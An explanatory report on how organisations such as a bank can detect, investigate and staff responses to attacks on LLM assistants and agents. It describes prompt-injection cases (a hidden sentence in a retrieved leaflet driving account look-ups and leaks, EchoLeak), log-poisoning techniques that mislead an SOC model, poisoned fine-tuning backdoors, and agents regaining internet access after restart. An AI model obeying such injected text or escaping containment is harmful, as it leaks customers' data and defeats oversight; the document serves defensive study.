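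The tests of prompt detectors were more limited. Maiorano loaded test prompts into working SIEM software but ran no trial with analysts. Liu used simulated tasks. Shire and Kim had two people check the labels on 200 prompts, but nobody investigated an alert. *LLMail-Inject* included real workplace emails from Enron, but they were more than 20 years old and were not SOC traffic.

### Traces left by models on a local computer

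Once an alert proves to be real, the investigator has to work out what happened. If a data scientist ran the model on a laptop, much of the evidence may be on that machine. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examines three popular programs for running language models locally. Ollama runs a model as a background service, LM Studio is a desktop chat application, and llama.cpp is a command-line tool that the other two build on.

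Murtuza installed each program on Windows and Linux, sent ten prompts, shut the computer down and searched the disk.

| Program | Found on disk | Missing from the prompt history |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | All prompts and answers, with times and model names | Nothing from the chat sessions |
| Ollama | All prompts typed at its command line | Answers, and prompts sent by other programs |
| llama.cpp | Prompts included in the command that started it | Everything typed in an interactive session |

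The gap in Ollama's history matters for applications like the bank's assistant, which would send prompts from another program. Ollama's server log can show when requests arrived, but it may include their text only if somebody has turned on detailed logging, so the bank would need the hosting application's records. For an interactive llama.cpp session, the prompts may exist only in the computer's memory, which is lost when the program stops. An analyst who switches off the laptop to contain an attack could destroy the best evidence.

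Other files show which models were on the machine. Ollama lists each model's parts and their cryptographic fingerprints. LM Studio stores models in folders named after their publisher and repository, and some of these folders can remain after the user deletes the model. A SOC could use them to find out who downloaded a malicious repository, such as the imitation OpenAI project, without relying on anyone's memory. LM Studio can also keep text from documents that a user discussed with the model, even after the user deletes the originals.

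Murtuza used software from August 2025, so file locations may have changed. The paper gives LM Studio's version as 0.3.24 but names an installer for version 0.2.22. The tests covered single computers rather than shared servers, and Murtuza's script generated all the user activity. An experienced attacker could delete or redirect many of these files.

### How access limits an investigation

Two investigators can study the same attack and reach different conclusions because they have access to different evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with a fictional financial firm. The firm's assistant, which runs on another company's model, begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction.

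| Investigator | Evidence within reach | What it can establish in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (white box) | Weights, training data and training records | Links the behaviour to poisoned examples from fine-tuning |
| Financial firm (grey box) | Prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and logs | Shows that the suspicious document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour |
| Regulator (black box) | Inputs, outputs and whatever others hand over | Shows a harmful pattern, but can't tell whether the model or its inputs caused it |

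Like the financial firm, a bank that rents its model could test whether removing a document stops the behaviour, but it couldn't search the provider's training data for a backdoor. The provider may also have changed the model by the time a regulator asks questions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a signed, time-stamped record that ties each answer to the exact model version, settings and documents behind it. There is no standard way to make such a record yet.

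More access doesn't always help an investigation. The bank's own logs were enough to explain the insurance leaflet attack, and the model's weights would have added very little. But the provider's evidence could be essential if the attack used a backdoor in the weights. Before requesting missing evidence, the investigator should decide which explanation it could confirm or rule out.

The evidence also disappears at different speeds. Temporary data in the model's processors may last less than a second. The full text sent to the model usually disappears with the request unless somebody has logged it. Retrieval stores change as people edit documents. Weights and training data last much longer but often belong to the provider. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend collecting the shortest-lived evidence first. Their process is sensible, but nobody has tested it on a set of real investigations.

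### Which agent records to keep

An investigator needs to explain both what an agent did and why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors include poor training data and a badly written system prompt. Contextual factors include a malicious document and a tool with too many permissions. Cognitive errors are observable failures in handling the task, such as overlooking an important input. One incident can have causes in all three groups.

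Their list of records goes beyond the 12 fields that CoSAI recommends. An organisation that runs agents should also be able to supply:

- the inputs and outputs of each component, including filters and the code that connects the model to its tools
- the model's written reasoning, where available
- changes to the model and the surrounding software
- settings that affect the model's answers, such as how much randomness it uses
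- each tool's version, errors, and state before and after the agent used it

Investigators can easily overlook the state of a tool. If an agent orders the wrong item, for example, they need to know what was already in the shopping basket. They also need to be careful with a model's written reasoning, because it doesn't always match how the model reached its decision.

EchoLeak, the weakness in Microsoft's Copilot, shows why such records matter. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that a malicious email had entered the assistant's context and that its filters had failed. They couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden instruction for a request from the user or had recognised it as suspicious and followed it anyway, two failures that might need different fixes. To find out which had occurred, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's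 reasoning and details of Microsoft's defences.

To protect personal data in these logs, Ezell and colleagues suggest sharing edited versions in ordinary incident reports and keeping the full records for a limited time in case investigators ask for them.

### Correct answers without supporting evidence

Language models can search long logs quickly, but an investigator needs to check their conclusions. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 64 cases from AgentDojo's simulated bank. In each case, an agent had used a tool, such as one for transferring money. The researchers chose one value from that action, such as the recipient's account number, and asked the models where it had come from.

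In one case, the agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it and gave its source as "in-3". A separate table showed that "in-3" meant the bill. Without the table, an investigator could see that the account number appeared on the bill, but the correct conclusion was that the evidence didn't show whether the agent had cited the bill.

The answer depended on the table in 28 cases. Reading the logs without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a source in 26 of them and was right in 22, but only by guessing. With the table, it reached a supported answer in 24 cases and an unsupported one in four. The other model, GPT-5.6 Luna, made 21 unsupported claims without the table and five with it. Of the 21, 12 were right.

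Over all 64 cases, adding the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49, but it raised the number supported by the evidence from 26 to 49. An ordinary accuracy score would therefore miss most of the improvement. In 11 cases, both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer, so asking a second model wouldn't have exposed those guesses either. A simple program that matched values and looked up references gave the right answer in all 64 cases, with or without the table.

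If the bank's logs record a source only as "passage 9", the bank needs to keep the table that links that number to a particular version of the leaflet. Even then, a citation shows only which source the agent named, not what caused it to act. Yun and colleagues didn't test human investigators, who might guess less often or be just as easily persuaded by a plausible answer. They also removed the tables on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often real systems lose them.

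### Log text that misleads an AI assistant

An attacker can choose some of the text that a security system logs, such as a web address or an attempted username. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested whether such text could mislead a language model that helps SOC analysts. The model, GPT-4o mini, had to classify log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. These three tasks were combined with four kinds of misleading text and four levels of defence, which gave 48 conditions. Each condition used 200 artificial log entries, 120 of which described attacks.

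A plain order to ignore earlier instructions never made the model classify an attack as harmless. Two other approaches worked much better. One falsely claimed to come from a member of the security team, and the other imitated the end of the log followed by a verdict. The table shows how often each succeeded on the task where it was most effective.

| Defence | False authority, classifying logs | Imitated verdict, summarising logs |
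|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% |
| Prompt marks log fields as untrusted data | 15% | 75% |
| Marked fields and a keyword filter | 22% | 27% |
| Marked fields and a fixed set of answers | 33% | 38% |

Adding a defence didn't always help. For example, restricting the model to fixed answers couldn't stop the false claim from influencing which one it chose. The misleading summaries were also hard to spot. They usually left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. They seldom labelled it harmless outright, so a search for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

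GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024 and is far behind current models, so these percentages don't estimate how often a current assistant would fail. Such results can go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, based on earlier research, predicted that a plain order to ignore instructions would work 92% of the time without defences, but the order never worked on the real model in the classification task. Newer models may also resist false claims of authority, or they may fail in ways this test didn't include. The study used no real SOC traffic and no human analysts, so it didn't measure how often a person would have caught the mistake.

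Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite specific log fields whenever it judges something harmless. Yun and colleagues found unsupported citations, so the bank should probably check those references with an ordinary program before an analyst relies on them. In the leaflet case, the program could confirm that the passage, the look-up and the link all belong to the same conversation, and the hidden sentence couldn't affect the result.

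## Guidance on who should monitor and respond

The bank's records and detectors will help only if someone is assigned to read the alerts, even at 02:14 on a Sunday. Government bodies, industry groups and cloud companies have published a lot of advice on responding to attacks on AI systems. They broadly agree on which logs to keep and which specialists to involve, but most are vague about who should read the alerts. The advice reflects what experienced people recommend, but it isn't evidence that organisations following it catch more attacks or recover faster.

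### CoSAI's two charts

In its July 2025 guidance for defenders, CoSAI gives day-to-day monitoring to SOC staff and to site reliability engineers, who keep online services running. The incident response framework that CoSAI published three months later is more detailed but less clear on this point. It contains two charts that show who does each task and who is accountable for it, meaning who has the final say. One covers the response to an incident:

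| Activity | Does the work | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | AI or machine learning engineer | Incident commander |
| Investigate the technical cause | AI or machine learning engineer | AI or machine learning engineer |
| Take the model offline | AI or machine learning engineer | Incident commander |
| Communicate with outsiders | Communications staff | Legal and compliance staff |
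| Write the final report | AI or machine learning engineer | Incident commander |

The incident commander, who runs the response, may well come from the SOC, but the chart has no column for SOC analysts. The other chart, which covers writing and maintaining playbooks, gives SOC staff four of the eight tasks and has no column for data scientists. Neither chart has a row for watching alerts, so a bank could adopt both and still not know who should receive them.

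CoSAI's sample playbooks also differ on whom to alert first. The playbook for attacks on an agent's stored memory sends the alert to an AI security response team, which most companies don't have. In the prompt injection playbook, software finds and contains the injection before anyone alerts the SOC. It suspends the session if a user typed the text, filters the document if the text came from a retrieval store, and takes the agent offline if the text was in the agent's own configuration. This is fast, but with the 1% false positive rate from the earlier example, it could suspend about 2,000 innocent customers' sessions a day. The bank would do better to filter documents automatically and leave suspensions to a person until it has a much more precise detection rule.

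### In-Q-Tel's guidebook and Japan's two measures

In-Q-Tel, a US non-profit that invests in technology for intelligence agencies, produced a guidebook on AI incidents in 2024. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides about that guidebook, lists nine topics for an organisation's policy. Four of them require each organisation to decide for itself who takes part in the response, who makes decisions during it, who is accountable for it and who revises the policy afterwards.

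Brennen also recommends writing a short-term containment plan before releasing any AI system, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The bank's plan could fit on one page. Under it, the bank might turn off the account look-up tool, keep answering general questions, and direct customers who want their balance to the ordinary account page.

*AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026), from the Japan AI Safety Institute, sets out what such a plan needs from the software and proposes judging a system on observability and controllability. An observable system lets staff see each component's inputs and outputs, so they can find the faulty one quickly. A controllable system lets them stop only that component and have people take over its work. If the bank's assistant logged every tool call but could only be switched off as a whole, it would score well on observability and poorly on controllability.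 The approach doesn't cover how to organise the staff, so it helps the engineers who build the switch more than the manager who decides who may use it.

### NIST's unfinished documents

Many organisations will look to SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response, which applies to attacks on any system and had its third revision in 2025. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) asks which real incidents would justify new guidance and notes that the current revision doesn't assume defenders use AI.

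NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), usually known as the Cyber AI Profile, is a preliminary draft that takes the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and adds considerations for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It also gives each outcome one of three priority levels. After receiving more than 1,400 comments, NIST explained in its *Discussion Essay* (2026) that it would prefer to drop the ranking, partly because a hospital and a shop, for example, have different priorities. It also feared that a low ranking could make it harder for a security team to get money for something its organisation badly needs. That is reasonable, but without the ranking the profile would not help the bank decide whether to connect the assistant to the SIEM before or after its other security work.

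American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* reported that NIST planned to release a full public draft in 2026. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the page for the renamed project, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The control overlays, which adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to AI, are also in progress. As of May, NIST (2026) planned separate volumes for predictive AI, generative AI, AI development and agents.

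| NIST document | Latest status | Use for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-61, revision 3 | Final since 2025; NIST plans an update | General procedure for any incident |
| Cyber AI Profile, now Cyber SI Profile | Preliminary draft from December 2025; comment period closed | Checklist of security outcomes |
| Control overlays | In development; volumes planned for 2026 to early 2027 | Specific controls for assistants and agents |
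| Taxonomy of attacks | Draft; comments open until 18 December 2026 | Consistent names for alerts |
| Report on the May 2026 workshop | Final since 2 November 2026 | List of gaps in current practice |

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices that are ready to use. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the document says they may also suit organisations that deploy such agents. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent. In July, OpenAI's agents regained internet access within a day of being restarted, which shows why this practice is needed.

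### What incident responders told NIST in May 2026

On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. Some speakers investigate attacks for a living, and their short talks reflect practice more closely than most written guidance.

Robert Saul runs the Amazon Web Services (AWS) team that helps customers respond to attacks. He points out in an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* that recovery depends on data scientists and machine learning engineers who "own model lineage" but may never have taken part in an incident response. Lineage is the record of which data and earlier models a model came from. At the bank, these people could say which version of the assistant to return to, but they might not have heard the term "chain of custody" before being called in during the night.

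*Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) describes three common gaps. Customers often lack prompt logs, model histories and records of agents' decisions, and nobody can create these after an incident. They also lose track of the keys and service accounts that AI systems use. If a bank's AI assistant and mortgage calculator share a credential for the account system, revoking it will break both. Finally, customers improvise containment and sometimes do more damage than the attacker. For example, stopping an agent partway through a task can leave incomplete records in other systems.

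Saul recommends a decision tree for each component that lists the business cost of each option and names the person with the authority to accept that cost. Analysts should also have a reference card that links likely questions to logs. One line of the bank's card might read "Which customers' answers used this document? Retrieval log, search by passage and version number." The slides don't give figures for how often these gaps occur, and the team sees only customers who have asked for help.

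James Perry, head of incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, described AI infrastructure as short-lived, complex and often unlogged. A data science team might rent a server for 40 minutes to fine-tune a model and then delete the server. Unless the server sends its logs elsewhere while running, an analyst who arrives the next day has nothing to examine. Perry presented a draft framework for investigating such systems.

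Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, argued that the usual response plan still works but has one weak point in each phase:

- **Detection:** The signs of an attack may be in the model's reasoning instead of network traffic.
- **Containment:** Responders have to limit what an agent is allowed to do, because cutting off part of the network may not stop it.
- **Recovery:** The organisation needs evidence that it has restored proper oversight as well as a repaired system.
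- **Forensics:** Investigators need a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. This presumably means the exact model version, settings, prompt and documents behind an answer.

The point about containment applies well to the bank, because disconnecting the assistant's server would end the service for everyone, while removing the assistant's permission to read accounts would stop balances from leaking. The point about detection is less convincing here, because the leaflet attack left an unnecessary look-up in the tool log, which an analyst could find without reading the model's reasoning.

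### Attack or malfunction

Saul, Lambros and Nimura want to extend existing incident response rather than replace it, as do the cloud companies. AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* tells customers to keep following its ordinary guide and adds seven elements to consider. Microsoft finds that most of the fundamentals still hold, though many teams are still developing the necessary skills and telemetry.

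But some incidents don't fit the existing definitions. If the bank's assistant misreads a genuine policy document and looks up accounts for no reason, nobody has broken in and every credential is valid. The Technology Policy Institute's summary of comments sent to NIST, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both consider SP 800-61 a poor fit for an authorised agent that causes harm. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes separate lines of work at NIST for attacks against AI and for harm from misuse or malfunction.

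This division may suit NIST better than a SOC, because an analyst often can't tell an attack from a malfunction at first. In the leaflet case, either would have started with the same odd look-up. The bank should therefore have the same people look at both first, and separate them once the cause is clear. Malfunctions could make up much of the work. In-Q-Tel analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% were unintentional, according to Brennen. The share is probably different now, because those incidents happened before most companies had a chatbot. Public reports may also miss more attacks than malfunctions, since attackers have more reason to hide than a company's customers have to keep quiet about a mistake.

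NIST hasn't settled who should do what either. The workshop had a panel on the subject, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work. In the meantime, an organisation can divide the monitoring in three main ways.

### The SOC monitors everything

A 24-hour SOC already has staff on duty at nights and weekends, a queue for alerts and a procedure for declaring an incident. It can also connect events in different systems. Suppose an attacker uses a stolen staff password to open a file server and, an hour later, to edit a document in the assistant's retrieval store. The data science team would see only an edit by an authorised colleague, while the SOC would see both events under one account.

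The danger is that analysts close alerts they don't understand, such as one about an unnecessary look-up of a customer's own balance. They may also relax once they trace an alert to a test, as OpenAI's responders seem to have done before the Hugging Face break-in.

This arrangement suits organisations that have a capable SOC and only a few AI applications, each with a narrow purpose. It works less well with an outside SOC that serves dozens of clients, unless the contract covers the applications' logs and gives the analysts somebody to call. Even an in-house SOC will need a data scientist on call.

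### The data science team monitors the model and escalates

The people who built the assistant know that a question about missed flights shouldn't lead to an account look-up. They can check the system prompt in a minute and correct a fault the same morning. If the organisation has no SOC, they may be the only people who could notice a problem.

However, data scientists may treat an attack as a quality problem. A data scientist who finds the hidden sentence in the insurance leaflet might delete the leaflet, add a line to the system prompt and go back to work. The assistant would behave properly again, but the evidence would be gone, 31 customers wouldn't know that their balances had leaked, and nobody would ask who had altered the leaflet. This is plausible because some practitioners in the interviews described earlier saw security as another team's field.

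It would help to have written rules that require the team to call the SOC whenever an answer contains an unfamiliar web address, an account system releases another customer's data, or nobody can explain an edit to a document. Night cover is harder to fix. A team of eight could put one person on call each week, but people who also work full days will soon resent being woken by false alarms.

Small companies without a SOC may have to work this way. It also makes sense for research groups whose experimental models have no access to customer data or important systems. It would be a poor choice for the bank's assistant, because an attack that starts on Friday evening could run until Monday.

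### A joint AI security team

CoSAI recommends that security leaders work closely with AI development leaders. A joint team goes further by putting analysts and machine learning engineers in the same group. One member can write a detection rule while another attacks a copy of the assistant to see whether the rule fires. They can also learn from each other's cases, which matters because few people start with both sets of skills.

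A joint team is expensive to run at all hours. Keeping one seat filled takes 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or at least five after allowing for holidays and sickness. A team of four can't cover every hour, and if everyone else assumes that it can, alerts will wait until morning. The bank could also lose most of its expertise when one or two people leave.

A joint team of security and data science staff is worth the money for a company that trains its own models or runs dozens of agents with access to important systems. Most other companies could have the SOC review alerts first, around the clock, and a small joint group write rules and handle difficult cases during the day.

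None of the guidance compares these arrangements directly, so the choice depends mostly on practical reasoning. Because the bank has one assistant and an existing SOC, it should probably make the SOC responsible for monitoring and put a data scientist on call. Surveys suggest that disputes over ownership are common, so the bank should also write the duties down.

### Duties for the bank's assistant

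Each row of the table has one accountable team, although others may do part of the work.

| Duty | Accountable team | Help from others | What the team must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Data science team | Platform team forwards the records to the SIEM | Complete records of retrieval, tool calls and versions, with limited access to conversation text |
| Rule writing | SOC | Data scientists describe normal use and send test attacks | Rules that fire on the test attacks without flooding the queue |
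| Triage | SOC | On-call data scientist; policy department | A first look at every serious alert, at any hour |
| Decision to shut down | SOC, through the incident commander | Customer service department agrees the acceptable cost in advance | A decision within 30 minutes |
| Rollback | Data science team | Policy department checks the documents | A return to a known good version of whatever changed |
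| Forensics | SOC | Data scientists, model provider and privacy specialist | Preserved evidence, a cause and a list of affected customers |
| Recovery | Data science team | SOC confirms that the attacker's way in is closed | Full service, with closer monitoring for a time |

The data science team is responsible for logging because only the application's builders can make it record the retrieved passages and tool calls. The SOC depends on those records, so it also needs an alert for when they stop arriving. If the assistant normally sends thousands of records an hour and the number drops to zero after a software update, someone should find out that day rather than during the next attack.

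The forensics row differs from CoSAI's chart, which makes an AI engineer accountable for the technical investigation. That could be right when the evidence is inside a model's weights. At the bank, the assistant's builders would be investigating their own mistakes, and most of them have never had to preserve evidence. The data scientists would still do much of the technical work under the SOC's direction.

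The bank should decide separately who can turn off the account look-up tool and who can shut down the whole assistant. In the earlier example, only one prompt in ten led to a look-up, so turning off the tool would cause little enough disruption for the customer service department to accept in advance. The analyst on duty could then have standing permission to do it. Shutting down the whole assistant would send many customers to the call centre, so that decision should stay with the incident commander. OpenAI adopted the same 30-minute limit after the Hugging Face break-in.

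Suppose the leaflet alert comes at 02:14 on a Sunday. The analyst reads the question and the retrieved passages, can't explain the look-up and turns off the tool at 02:25. Balances stop leaking, but the assistant may still add the attacker's link to its answers, so the analyst calls the on-call data scientist. By 02:50 they have copied the retrieval store and removed the leaflet. The incident commander decides to keep the rest of the assistant running.

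They shouldn't restore Friday's copy of the whole store, because if the policy department changed a savings rate on Saturday, the assistant would go back to quoting the old one. Rolling back the model wouldn't help, because the model hadn't changed. On Monday the policy department can check the other documents from the same insurer, and the data science team can restore look-ups once the SOC agrees that the route is closed.

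### What the provider can see and the bank can't

Under cloud companies' shared responsibility models, the company protects its buildings, machines and underlying software, while the customer protects its own accounts, data and settings. CoSAI's incident response framework extends this idea to AI. Providers are responsible for the model's basic robustness, its safety training, the servers it runs on and its standard safeguards. Customers are responsible for prompts, retrieved documents, filtering and incident detection.

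The boundary is blurred for prompt injection. When the model follows the hidden sentence in the leaflet, the provider could have made the model more resistant and the bank could have filtered the document. Under CoSAI's division, the bank still has to notice the attack. Yet some of the evidence it may want is in the provider's hands:

| Evidence the provider holds | Question it could answer | The bank's partial substitute |
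|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model and its safety filters | Did the model behind the address change that day? | A fixed version, and the same test questions every day |
| Network addresses that used the bank's key | Has somebody stolen the key? | A separate key for each program, and its own count of calls |
| Attacks on other customers | Is the bank the only target? | Warnings from an industry sharing group |
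| Training data, weights and training records | Does the model contain a backdoor? | The same questions put to a different model |
| Staff access to the provider's servers | Has someone at the provider read the bank's prompts? | None, apart from a contractual duty to tell the bank |

The substitutes vary in quality. Daily test questions will reveal a large change in the model but could easily miss a small one. If a second model gives a normal answer where the first gives a strange one, the first may have a backdoor or may just be worse at that question.

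OWASP's (2025) guide to incident response has a separate part on attacks on outside model providers. The bank should prepare for an attack in which its own systems are working normally and it first learns of the attack from the provider or the press. It would need to know which of its applications use that provider, what data it has sent there and whether it can switch to another model.

The bank also needs to know whom to contact. CoSAI warns that ordinary vendor support staff won't recognise inconsistent answers from a model as a security incident. A request for help could spend days in the same queue as complaints about slow responses. The contract should name a security contact, set a time for the first reply and state which records the provider will preserve on request. The bank's logs should include the provider's reference number for each model call, so that both can refer to the same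 request without the bank sending a customer's whole conversation.

### How privacy limits prompt logs

Customers volunteer personal information in the bank's chat window. Someone who wants to delay a loan payment, for example, might mention a divorce or cancer treatment. The data science team wants to keep the conversation to improve the assistant, the SOC wants it as evidence, and the customer may expect that nobody will read it. CoSAI's framework calls for both privacy controls on prompt logs and an auditable history of prompts, but gives little detail on how to reconcile them.

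If the bank has customers in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. It allows security logging, but the bank must collect only the personal data it needs for that purpose and keep it no longer than necessary. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so the bank has to choose one and be able to justify it. Using security logs to train the next model would be a different purpose and need its own justification.

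Removing personal details before storage helps, but it can also remove the evidence. If the software replaces every account number with "[removed]", an analyst can no longer see that the number in an answer belonged to somebody else. A better method always replaces the same number with the same code, so the analyst can match the code in the answer to the code in the look-up without learning the number. The software has to make the codes with a secret key, or someone who stole the logs could calculate the codes for all 100 million eight-digit numbers and work out the original numbers. Details such as an illness are harder to remove because they don't follow a pattern.

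Access rules can protect sensitive data that masking misses. A tier 1 analyst could see the tool calls, the document versions and the flagged conversation, but would need a second person's approval to search other customers' conversations. The system should also log those searches.

How long to keep the text is harder to decide. Saul advises checking that logs last at least as long as the organisation's average time to detect an incident. This is a useful minimum, but an average can hide slow detections. If the bank discovers nine incidents after 10 days each and a tenth after 200 days, the average is 29 days. A 30-day limit would meet Saul's test but lose the conversations from the slowest case, which may be the most serious. The bank could keep full conversations for 60 days and keep tool calls, document versions and coded account numbers for a year. When the SOC declares an incident, it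 should be able to stop the automatic deletion of the affected conversations.

The same questions apply to the provider's copies. A contract that forbids the provider from storing prompts protects customers, but the provider then can't supply them if the bank's own log fails. This is probably a good tradeoff for a bank that keeps reliable logs.

Keeping too few records can also harm customers' privacy. CoSAI notes that a leak of personal data through an AI system can trigger the same reporting duties as any other breach, and under the GDPR an organisation generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. With its records of the leaflet attack, the bank could warn the 31 customers whose answers contained the link. Without those records, it might have to warn everyone who had used the assistant since Friday, and it couldn't tell any of them whether their balances had leaked.

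## Training for security analysts and data science teams

The people on the bank's rota must be able to carry out their assigned duties. Many organisations now offer courses in AI security. Most teach people to secure AI applications, attack them or use AI in a SOC, but few seem to give much practice in investigating an attack on a chatbot that another team built. There is also very little evidence on how well any of these courses work.

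### What each role must be able to do

Somebody can define prompt injection correctly and still close the wrong alert, so each skill in the table comes with a practical test.

| Role | Skill after training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| First-line (tier 1) analyst | Read a trace of a question, retrieved text, tool calls and answer, and know when to escalate | Sort 20 traces, five of them attacks, in 100 minutes |
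| Investigator (tier 2) | Tell an injection from drift or a software fault | Explain three similar cases with different causes, citing the records |
| Detection engineer | Write a rule for the assistant's telemetry and measure its errors | Catch injections that a colleague wrote, within an agreed number of false alerts |
| Data scientist | Preserve evidence, then roll back whatever changed | Copy the evidence and restore an earlier version on a test system |

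A first-line analyst doesn't need to know how a language model works. The analyst should escalate a trace if part of it is missing or if a tool call doesn't fit the question, even if the access controls allowed the call.

An investigator can often separate the three causes by looking at which conversations went wrong. After an injection, the affected conversations usually share a piece of text, such as a retrieved passage. A software fault tends to start with a release and affects conversations that have no text in common. Drift builds gradually over many conversations. These are only tendencies, so the investigator should test the most likely cause by rerunning a question with and without the suspicious passage, on a copy of the assistant that can't reach real accounts.

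One rerun isn't enough to reproduce the problem reliably. In the insurance leaflet case, 31 of the 214 conversations that used the altered passage (about 14%) ended with the attacker's link. If every rerun had the same chance of producing the link, a single rerun would fail to produce it 86% of the time, but 20 reruns would all fail only about 4% of the time.

The detection engineer shouldn't write all the test attacks, because people tend to think of attacks their own rules would catch. When preserving evidence, a data scientist should copy the retrieval store, system prompt, model version and settings before changing any of them. Recording who made each copy and when, along with the copy's cryptographic hash, lets the SOC show later that nobody altered it.

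### Courses and certificates

SANS sells courses on defending, attacking and using AI. *SEC411* introduces security staff to defending language models, and *SEC545* covers the defence of whole AI applications in more depth. *SEC536* teaches penetration testing of AI systems. *SEC450* trains SOC analysts who work with AI tools, and *SEC598* teaches security teams to use AI to automate their work.

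| Course | Main subject | Labs | Most useful to the bank for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC411 | Defending AI | 5 | Understanding prompts and retrieved text |
| SEC545 | Defending AI | 20 | Securing the retrieval store, tools and model files |
| SEC536 | Attacking AI | 15 | Writing realistic test attacks |
| SEC450 | Using AI in a SOC | 19 | Triage, escalation and rule writing |
| SEC598 | Using AI in security teams | 25 | Automating rules and responses |

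None of the five syllabuses covers all the skills the bank needs. SEC411 lists incident response and links to SOC monitoring among its topics. Its labs cover language model basics, how models split text into tokens, prompt injection, retrieval, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Students attack and defend these systems, but no lab has them work through a full incident from its logs.

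In SEC545, students compromise a vector database (often used to hold a retrieval store), attack model files and secure a deployment pipeline. The incident-handling part teaches them to use AI in investigations, not to investigate attacks on AI. GIAC, which awards the related certificate, likewise says holders can "audit and secure" generative AI applications.

SEC450 comes closest to a SOC analyst's daily work. Students separate facts from assumptions, decide when to escalate, and write and test Sigma rules, but the evidence they use comes mostly from networks, computers and email. The course covers prompt injection as a risk to the SOC's own AI tools. A first-line analyst at the bank would probably gain most from applying SEC450's methods to records like those in SEC545, but someone would have to create that training.

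Job titles don't show clearly which training someone needs. Lee's *Own AI Securely with SANS* divides the field into protecting, using and governing AI. Its list of careers includes an "AI SOC Orchestrator", who manages AI agents that look for threats, and the suggested training for that job includes SEC450 and SEC598. But the intended roles for SEC545 also include this job. A manager who wants someone to monitor the bank's assistant should therefore check a course's list of labs before looking at the job titles it is meant for.

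Graduate School USA's *Applied AI Security Certificate Program* has a syllabus closer to the investigator's and data scientist's skills. It covers containment, distinguishing a model's degradation from a compromise, rolling back a model and checking it after an incident. Cybrary's *Preparing Your SOC for AI* is mainly about using AI, although incident responders who take it also adapt playbooks for AI-specific events. The professional association ISACA offers managers a certificate in AI security management. Governance and programme management, including incident response policy, make up 31% of its 90-question exam, and passing would be weak evidence that somebody can read a tool-call trace.

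### The NICE framework and university programmes

Employers and colleges in the United States often describe cybersecurity jobs with the NICE framework, NIST's catalogue of tasks, knowledge and skills. The version 2.0.0 definition of its AI Security competency area, quoted by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, covered securing AI against cyberattacks, containing AI and countering its malicious use. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) redefines the area as the ability to understand AI systems and use them securely, with the most benefit and the least risk.

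An employee who never pastes customer data into a public chatbot fits the new definition fairly well, but may not know how to investigate an attack on a chatbot. The area has 70 knowledge statements and only 20 skill statements. Some of these statements may well concern attacks, so an employer should choose individual statements instead of copying the area's title into a job advertisement. NIST intended the area to be broad and basic, and expected some of the framework's job descriptions might need their own AI tasks.

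The National Security Agency and the National Science Foundation distinguish more clearly between securing AI systems (SecureAI) and using AI for cybersecurity (AICyber) in their programmes for US colleges. By July 2026, ten institutions had an approved AICyber programme and three had an approved SecureAI programme, according to the slides for NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026). One university had both. The programmes only began in 2025, so the gap may partly reflect which courses colleges already taught.

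Both programmes start with cybersecurity and machine learning. SecureAI then requires units on adversarial learning and securing the AI life cycle, while AICyber requires networking and network defence. An investigator at the bank would need some of each, so a graduate of either programme will probably have to learn the rest at work.

### Contests, simulated attacks and tabletop exercises

In a capture-the-flag contest, players solve security puzzles to find hidden pieces of text. These contests are an inexpensive way to show people that a model can be attacked. CrowdStrike's *Introducing "AI Unlocked"* (2026) announces an online challenge in which players pass through three virtual rooms by persuading an AI supervisor to reveal secret phrases. Players learn what direct injection is like for an attacker, but they don't see the logs, and an indirect injection would look quite different.

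Kakkad and colleagues built a data poisoning challenge for picoCTF, a contest for students, with a chatbot as the target. None of the participants in their earlier research had mentioned learning about attacks on models from such contests. In *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) study contests where players solve ordinary security puzzles with help from language models. Their advice to require evidence for each solution would also suit a contest about defending AI, because it makes a lucky guess worth less.

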